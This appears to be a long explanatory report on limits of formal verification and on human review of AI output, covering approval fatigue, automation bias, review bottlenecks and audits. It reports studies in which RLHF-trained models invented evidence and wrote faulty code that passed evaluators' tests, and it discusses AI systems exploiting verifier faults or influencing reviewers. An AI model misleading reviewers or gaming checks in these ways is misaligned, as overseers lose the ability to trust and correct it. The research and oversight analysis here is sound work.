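Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in verified systems, including faults in the protocols. They also sampled a year of fault reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes with few users, but they offer a plausible reason why verified parts would have fewer faults. A single mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, while a verified part fails only if the developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification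 or the verifier that hides the first.

It is not always clear which parts of a product count as verified. In February 2026 the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its cryptography library. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a public quarrel with Cryspen, replied that it had found three: two in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

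### What the model leaves out

A proof of safety applies to a mathematical model of how the program runs. Necula and Lee's idealised processor, for example, has registers and memory but no clock, so a theorem about it can establish which addresses a program reads but not how long the reads take.

To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can change how quickly later instructions run. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, used these timing differences to work out secret data. Formal proofs did not protect against them, as Alan Coopersmith (2026) remarked on a security mailing list, because processors did things that the proofs' models did not include. A newer model can include timing, but only once someone realises that it matters.

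Models of physical situations leave out more. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software while working on Amazon's drones. The formally verified software was guaranteed to work if, for instance, two objects flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. Cook observed that nobody would need collision-avoidance software if objects moved that perfectly. A more realistic model could allow for wind and measurement errors within stated limits. The proof would apply only while conditions stayed within those limits, which somebody would have to check by measurement.

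People's reactions are even harder to model. Suppose an AI system advises somebody to take two painkillers with a meal. This is harmless for most people but could injure someone already taking another medicine with the same ingredient. A specification of "harmless advice" would have to describe the reader, predict what the reader will do and define harm, and there is no agreed formal way to do any of these.

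One way round this is to define advice as harmless if a second language model scores it highly enough. A proof checker could then confirm that the advice received that score, but the proof would show only that the second model gave it. The quality of the advice would depend entirely on that model's judgement. The hotel ratings in the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues described have the same weakness.

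### The program and the network that wrote it

A proof that a program returns the maximum of every list covers every input to that program. If a language model wrote the program, the proof does not cover the next program the model writes, because the proof is not about the model. It also does not depend on the aims that training gave the model, so the checker gives the same verdict on the same program whichever model wrote it.

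A theorem about the model itself would have to cover everything it might write. If *N*(*p*) is the output of a network *N* for a prompt *p*, the theorem would have the form

∀ *p*: Good(*p*, *N*(*p*))

A theorem that all of a model's answers are "Good" is false if even one answer is wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote faulty code for some of the VeriContest problems, so the theorem is false for GPT-5.5 even if "Good" only means that the code is correct. Proofs about individual programs can still be useful when the model is unreliable, because a reviewer who requires a proof with each program can use the correct ones and reject the rest.

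For a model that answers any kind of question, "Good" would also have to cover medical advice and forecasts, so it would include properties that nobody can define formally. A proof could establish that the software running the network multiplies and adds its numbers correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody has written down what each should contribute.

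Proofs about each tool by itself would not reveal the unintended effects of an agent combining them. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* warns that tools that seem harmless separately, such as one that displays files and one that fetches web pages, may together allow something nobody intended.

### The case for wider use

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues for relying on proofs much more widely. Its term "Scalable Formal Oversight" covers any plan that uses formal methods to confine an AI system, including the "Guaranteed Safe AI" framework that Dalrymple and colleagues introduced in 2024. AI systems are becoming more capable, and it may be impossible to give them reliably good aims. People will want to use them anyway, so they need a way to audit the work of a system they do not trust, and formal proofs offer one for code.

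The essay claims that formal methods have two advantages over other approaches to AI safety. A proof doesn't depend on the model that produced it, and if people can state the safety requirement formally, the result is as reliable as the formal method. When one language model judges another's output, the reliability of the verdict is a messy statistical question. The usual objection to formal methods has been the work they require, but the essay predicts that AI will remove most of it.

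Its author concedes that a program might meet its specification and still be dangerous in a way the specification does not cover. The author also concedes that a very capable system might find a fault in the verifier, or get what it wants by influencing the people who read its output. Many tasks have nothing to do with code, and on these the author refers readers to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The author says that nobody has come close to making specifications easy to write, and doubts that the programme can work until somebody does.

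One reader replied that better tools would move this last problem rather than solve it. Once a question such as "Is this system safe?" is formalised, a machine can check whether safety follows from the specification, but no proof can establish that the specification describes the world accurately. The author agreed. Another reader asked whether the research might make misaligned AI agents better at programming. The author shared this concern but expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway, and was unsure whether it would be any good at formal methods by then.

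That doubt now looks too pessimistic. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every VeriContest problem, so the prediction that proofs would become easy to produce has held up for small programs that already have specifications.

How far a checked proof can be trusted still depends partly on the model that wrote it. A checker treats all proofs alike, but its unknown faults matter more when the model is good at finding them. In 2026, models found several such faults in Lean's kernel, and stronger models will probably find subtler ones. Proofs from such models need several up-to-date checkers that do not share code, run on a machine the model cannot influence.

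The evidence supports the claim about reliability well for the verified parts of a program, where neither bug study found a fault. But the claim extends to the whole product only if somebody also tests the connecting code and the assumptions about the machine. This testing can take little work. The tools that Fonseca and colleagues built for it could detect 13 of the 16 faults in their study, and a typical system had only a few hundred lines of code to test.

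The objection that program proofs do not cover tasks outside code is correct. A company that required a proof for every program its AI systems wrote would still need another way to check the advice, plans and forecasts those systems produce.

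## How people review AI output, and what they miss

People still do the checking for advice, plans and much everyday code, and how thoroughly they check varies widely. Suppose an AI agent has fixed a billing error in an online shop by changing 600 lines of code in 20 files. The table lists four ways to review the change, from least to most effort.

| Form of review | What the reviewer does | What can slip through |
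|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Allows or blocks each command as the agent proposes it | Harm that no single command reveals |
| Spot-checking | Reads two of the 20 files | Faults in the other 18 |
| Reading in full | Reads every changed line | Faults the reviewer reads past |
| Redoing the work | Corrects the error independently and compares the results | Mistakes that both versions share |

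Redoing the work uses up most of the time the AI saved, so it makes sense mainly for short or very important pieces. Spot-checking is quick but catches few faults. A reviewer who picks two of 20 files at random, and notices 60 per cent of the faults in them, has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent chance of catching any particular fault.

Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if something points them to the doubtful items. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. Reaching a target of 76 per cent required human review of 39.2 per cent of the first agent's cases but only 29.6 per cent of the second's. The amount of review needed depends on how well an agent's stated confidence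 separates its wrong answers from its right ones.

### Approving an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

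To find out how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers blocked it, a miss rate of 86.4 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

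A classifier, here a model that screens commands for risk, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 943. The classifier now replaces most permission requests by default on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The stakes did not change during a session, though, so they can't explain why testers caught less later on. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published these figures to justify the new default, and it does not report how often the classifier blocks safe commands.

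In real use, many people stop deciding whether to approve the AI's actions. Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code's users had either switched off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Users rejected plans much more often than commands. When Claude described what it intended to do and asked for approval, they rejected 39 per cent of its proposals. A plan arrives once and covers the whole task, so it may seem more worth reading than one command in a long series. But some of these users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the figure doesn't show that they caught more faults.

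### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They hold that to oversee a system effectively, a person must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change what happens. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button is broken, if the option to override disappears within a split second, or if the organisation ignores objections. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the outcome. They also felt less knowledgeable, so taking away people's causal power may weaken their understanding of the situation.

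Epistemic access means knowing enough about a situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they worked with AI. They also reported reviewing fewer proposed changes and spending less time stepping through code to see how it ran. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything broke and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

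Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, and it also requires staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles when almost nothing ever happens. A normal person's mind will wander, however good the controls are. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test looks like the same problem developing over minutes.

Finally, reviewers have to want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who checks an AI system's ranking for unfairness may also be responsible for inviting the strongest candidates, and the two duties can conflict. A reviewer who must write a report after every override may let a doubtful result pass.

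Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A company does not have effective oversight if its reviewer lacks the time to understand the output or the power to stop it, though the company can still blame the reviewer when things go wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It is most likely when the machine is usually right, because checking then rarely finds a fault. A perfect reviewer who spends five minutes on each output finds a fault every 25 minutes on average if one output in five is faulty, but takes more than eight hours per fault if one in 100 is. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is a rational response to a reliable system, but that people can learn to be careless after a long run without bad consequences.

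A suggestion can also mislead someone who does check. A judge who has seen a defendant's high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Because of this effect, called anchoring, a reviewer may read the whole file and still reach the machine's conclusion for the wrong reasons.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey with more than 100 respondents, only 25.0 per cent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1 per cent said they had at some time accepted code that later proved to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often, and they were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right". These figures are self-reported, so they leave out any bugs the respondents never discovered.

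Respondents with at least eight years of experience were much more likely to read every line. Between 9.7 and 12.9 per cent of those with up to seven years did so, compared with 50.0 per cent of those with eight to 15 years and 53.3 per cent of those with more. Anyone with eight years' experience in late 2026 learned to program before AI coding assistants were common, so newer developers may not become equally careful with time.

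### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers to examine whether people and AI systems correct each other's mistakes. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

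Each effect size, *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

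The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
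|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, accuracy fell from the AI's 73 per cent to 69 per cent when people could overrule it. In every 100 answers, they must have made four more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. On the birds, where the AI also made 27 mistakes in 100, people corrected at least 17 of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

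Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. People audited the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

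This is discouraging for oversight, because as models improve, human intervention will lower average performance on more tasks. But oversight often exists to stop rare, serious failures, which barely affect the average. A reviewer who spoils a few good answers may still be worth having if they stop one disaster. Researchers need to test separately whether reviewers do this, and in Anthropic's experiment the testers added very little to the classifier.

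### Training on human approval

If developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, the reviewers' mistakes can also change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then use the second model's scores to train the first, so the first can learn to make whatever mistakes people tend to approve.

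Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and defended its answers, and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They saw output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

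| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, ratings made for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly improved. The question-answering model learned to invent evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite its faults. It passed those tests partly because Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available, since evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

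The experiment had serious flaws, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training program cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions. The model that scored the answers saw no story, so it could reward answers only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

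The 2024 numbers are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads reviewers, but the general risk is better established. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF brought the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. In a test about selling products, it also produced more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements.

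### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer who stays alert may gradually become less able to recognise faults. Bodkin and colleagues recount a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's skills fade. An operator whose chemical plant normally runs automatically gets little practice at running it by hand, but has to take over at once when the automatic controls fail, probably in unusual conditions.

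AI assistance may also keep people from acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference. That group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

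The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing AI-written code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably gave them useful practice at debugging.

Results within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant:

| Way of working | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
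| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the differences may partly reflect ability. The differences still suggest that using AI need not prevent learning. But getting people to practise without it may be difficult. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

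In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. They had 54 computer science students build a web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users built better games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand the least.

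All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it started from better code but did not do much better on this task. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Neither experiment measured how many faults people would miss in a real review, but people seem unlikely to reliably find faults in code they don't understand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

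European law makes human oversight compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

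- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

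The Act does not define "effectively" or set a maximum miss rate or a minimum time per decision. Bodkin and colleagues note that it also does not specify how well overseers must understand the system. Sterz and colleagues find some requirements more concrete than others. A stop button is specific, but understanding a system's limits could mean almost anything. They also point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, although a reviewer may need to understand both. Technical standards are meant to add some detail, but courts will have to decide whether a particular arrangement is effective.

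The requirement on automation bias covers only awareness. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, whether or not that helps anyone find more faults. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) makes a related criticism, that current rules in general assume people are already capable of oversight and offer no way to develop that ability.

### What makes review better

Reviewers can learn to spot errors by practising on faulty output. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who received deliberately faulty AI-written code said it gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs. These self-reports do not show how much the students improved.

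Accountability can make people check more carefully. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify information and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to use this effect through "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. No frontier AI company is known to make continued development depend on such audits.

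If reviewers have to justify only their overrides, accepting the AI's answer becomes the safer choice for them. Under a fairer rule, they would also have to explain some of the outputs they accepted.

To reduce anchoring, reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's answer. A doctor might write down a diagnosis first, and a code reviewer might list the cases that a correct change must handle. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to partly counter anchoring, although people then like the system less. It also takes longer, because the reviewer redoes part of the work. Splitting the task between the person and the AI may also help. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the two handled different parts, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the split was the cause.

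All of these remedies take time, and reviewers often have very little. The stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment were about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Reading one takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had three minutes. Even before the RLHF training, they were wrong on more than 40 per cent of the questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not compare time limits, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from time alone.

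Longer reviews soon take a lot of time. Reviewing 1,000 code changes at ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

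## Deciding what people read when there is too much to read

AI has sharply increased the amount of code that companies have to review. Bodkin and colleagues collected the leading companies' own figures for 2026. Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its main codebase. Greg Brockman put the figure at 80 per cent for OpenAI, and Sundar Pichai put it at 75 per cent of new code for Google, which he said engineers had approved. When reviewers can't keep up, somebody has to decide which output a person reads and what happens to the rest.

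### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

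The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for review, and a release is a finished version of the software.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
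| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

On these averages, a pull request contains about seven times as many lines as before, so a reviewer has more requests to deal with and more to read in each. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone. They can't release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

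Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output must be combined with human effort at each stage before it can move to the next. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At 0.25, if AI output becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, a producer will use only about 2.5 per cent more of it per hour of human work.

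A single stage of such a model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, looks like this:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the AI output, *H* is the human effort and *Y* is the result. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If both inputs start at 1, the result is also 1. If *H* stays at 1, doubling *X* raises the result to 1.21, and no further increase in *X* can raise it above 1.26.

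The estimate does not show that review is the stage delaying releases, because a release also requires testing and decisions about what to build. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use, so there may have been no demand for some of the extra code.

### Slower and stricter review inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied the review stage directly, using records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. In the August version of the paper, which covers about 700 firms, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 per cent and the number of pull requests by 23 per cent. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of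 more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent code back for revision more often.

A November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main figures. Lines of code rose by 44 per cent and pull requests by 35.7 per cent. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 per cent, and comments per change by 38.6 per cent. Firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, with review work up by an estimated 43.4 per cent and coding work down by 22.7 per cent.

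These results support the idea of a bottleneck, but it may be loosening. The November estimate is that completed tasks rose by 13.7 per cent, which is only borderline significant but above the ceiling in the August version. The sample of firms also changed, however. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams were approving AI-written code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. Reviewers at these firms seem to have slowed production because they were catching faults.

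Woodruff adds that firms which pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports give little information about serious failures. The study has no data on outages. New staff may not shorten the review queue quickly, since people who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of reviews.

### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues found a different pattern in public AI projects on GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026, using 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. The median regular contributor's output rose 183 per cent, from about 6,300 lines in the first period to 17,700 in the last quarter. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of that level for changes with traceable AI involvement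 and 46 per cent for others.

Multiplying the change in code by the change in comments per line gives a rough estimate of how reviewers' total effort changed. With 2.83 times as much code and 46 per cent as many comments per line, a contributor would receive about 1.3 times as many comments in total. For contributors who used AI, whose output tripled, the figure is about 1.1. Reviewers may therefore have been writing about as many comments as before, even though there was much more code.

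Among changes with no sign of AI, the share reviewed by another person stayed close to 80 per cent. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30 per cent by 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent.

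Comment counts are a poor measure of reviewers' attention. A reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, and the line count includes automatically generated files that nobody was expected to read. AI probably also wrote some of the changes without traceable AI involvement, because several tools leave no mark. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, comments per change rose, perhaps because the code was worse. Bodkin and colleagues themselves treat a falling comment rate only as a reason to investigate.

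AI agents may not have directly caused the decline. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, and 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

Later repairs are a more direct sign of what reviewers missed. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged changes by AI agents with 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10 per cent of the human changes needed a fix, about 15 per cent of the agents' changes would need one. When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent wrote the fix about 70 per cent of the time, so part of the difference could come from agents readily fixing what people would have left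 alone.

### What the AI companies report about their own review

Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In August 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all of this without understanding the result.

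In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at its third step, moving towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that there was no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are individual remarks, and neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand the code. The closest figure is how often people intervene in an agent's work, but people can intervene because they notice that code has failed, without understanding it.

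### Sorting by risk

Suppose reviewers have 40 hours to check 1,000 changes, 50 of which are faulty. At ten minutes each, they can read 240. If they choose at random, they will read 12 of the faulty ones on average. Now suppose 200 of the changes affect payments, passwords or customer data, and these include 30 of the 50 faulty changes. If the reviewers read all 200, plus 40 of the others at random, they will read about 31 faulty changes on average.

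A good ranking also considers how much damage a fault could do. A small change to the code that deletes customer accounts may deserve more attention than a large change to a help page, even if the small change is less likely to contain a mistake. Firms sometimes adopt review rules after an accident. Woodruff reports that one engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

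In the example, 19 faulty changes remain among the 760 that nobody reads. The ranking also reflects what people already believe is risky, so reviewers who follow it may take a long time to discover a new kind of fault in the help pages. Reading some low-risk changes at random lets them estimate how many faults remain in the changes they would otherwise skip.

### Sampling at random

If a share *p* of all items would fail a check, a single randomly chosen item passes with probability 1 − *p*. All of *n* items pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that the failures are independent. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

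1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to work out how many audits a company would need:

| Share of items that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

At a failure rate of 5 per cent, 90 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 90 miss is 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1 per cent. At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits are enough. The number of audits needed does not depend on how much output there is, which makes sampling attractive when volume keeps growing.

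The formula assumes that the check detects every failure. If it misses half of them, a failure rate of 5 per cent looks like 2.5 per cent, and the number of audits needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one rises from 90 to 182. Sampling also leaves most failures in place. If 50 of 1,000 items are failures, 90 audits would find four or five. For a fault that affects one item in 1,000, a 99 per cent chance of finding it at least once would take about 4,600 audits. Sampling can therefore detect a general decline in standards, but it is a poor defence against a rare disaster.

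### Escalating when the system is unsure

An AI system can also handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Tests on hospital records by Chatrath and colleagues showed that the work saved depends on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. Many systems are not, so whoever sets the threshold needs cases with known answers to find a confidence level above which the system makes few enough mistakes, with a margin for luck. If 300 test cases lie above the threshold and all are correct, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, since a system with that error rate would get all 300 right about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning,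 supporting a limit of 0.5 per cent takes about 600 cases, all correct. With fewer cases, a cautious organisation would raise the threshold and send more work to people.

Under this arrangement, people never review confident mistakes. The threshold may also stop working when the cases change, for instance when a hospital starts using a new kind of scan. Random checks of the confident answers can reveal both problems.

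### Slowing production

If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, a new change waits two weeks for review. Reordering the queue does not shorten it, so the organisation must eventually review faster, let some changes through unread or produce fewer. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, limiting the size of each change and having authors review their own AI-written code before submitting it.

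Slow review limits how much software gets produced. Woodruff reports a simulation in which Chen and Stratton project software output to 2031. Output rises by 57.8 per cent and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4 per cent if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by letting more changes through automatically, which would shorten measured approval times even if nobody still understood the changes. AI reviewers may make real review faster, but they raise the same worry if people stop reading the changes altogether.

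### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which check the people as well as the output. Each audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors study it without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors must explain how the work was designed, what the code does, how it can fail and why they made their choices. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

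Every important aspect of the work needs at least one person in the room who understands it. The standard is highest for the design, the code and the research process. Contributors must know the results well, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole can't. A serious gap in understanding leads to a failing grade. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work until the contributors close the gap, and a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything after repeated failures. Contributors can appeal to a review board.

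Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a system that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system would leave a training run that stops early out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails, although people had reviewed all of its changes and its review times were normal.

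In a second invented case, an engineer reran a test after a strange result and reported only the second run. The engineer admits that the cause of the strange result is unknown and that leaving out the first run was not justified. The auditors criticise the research but pass the team, because the engineer understands what was done and what remains uncertain. A pass is therefore evidence that somebody understands the work, but the work may still be wrong.

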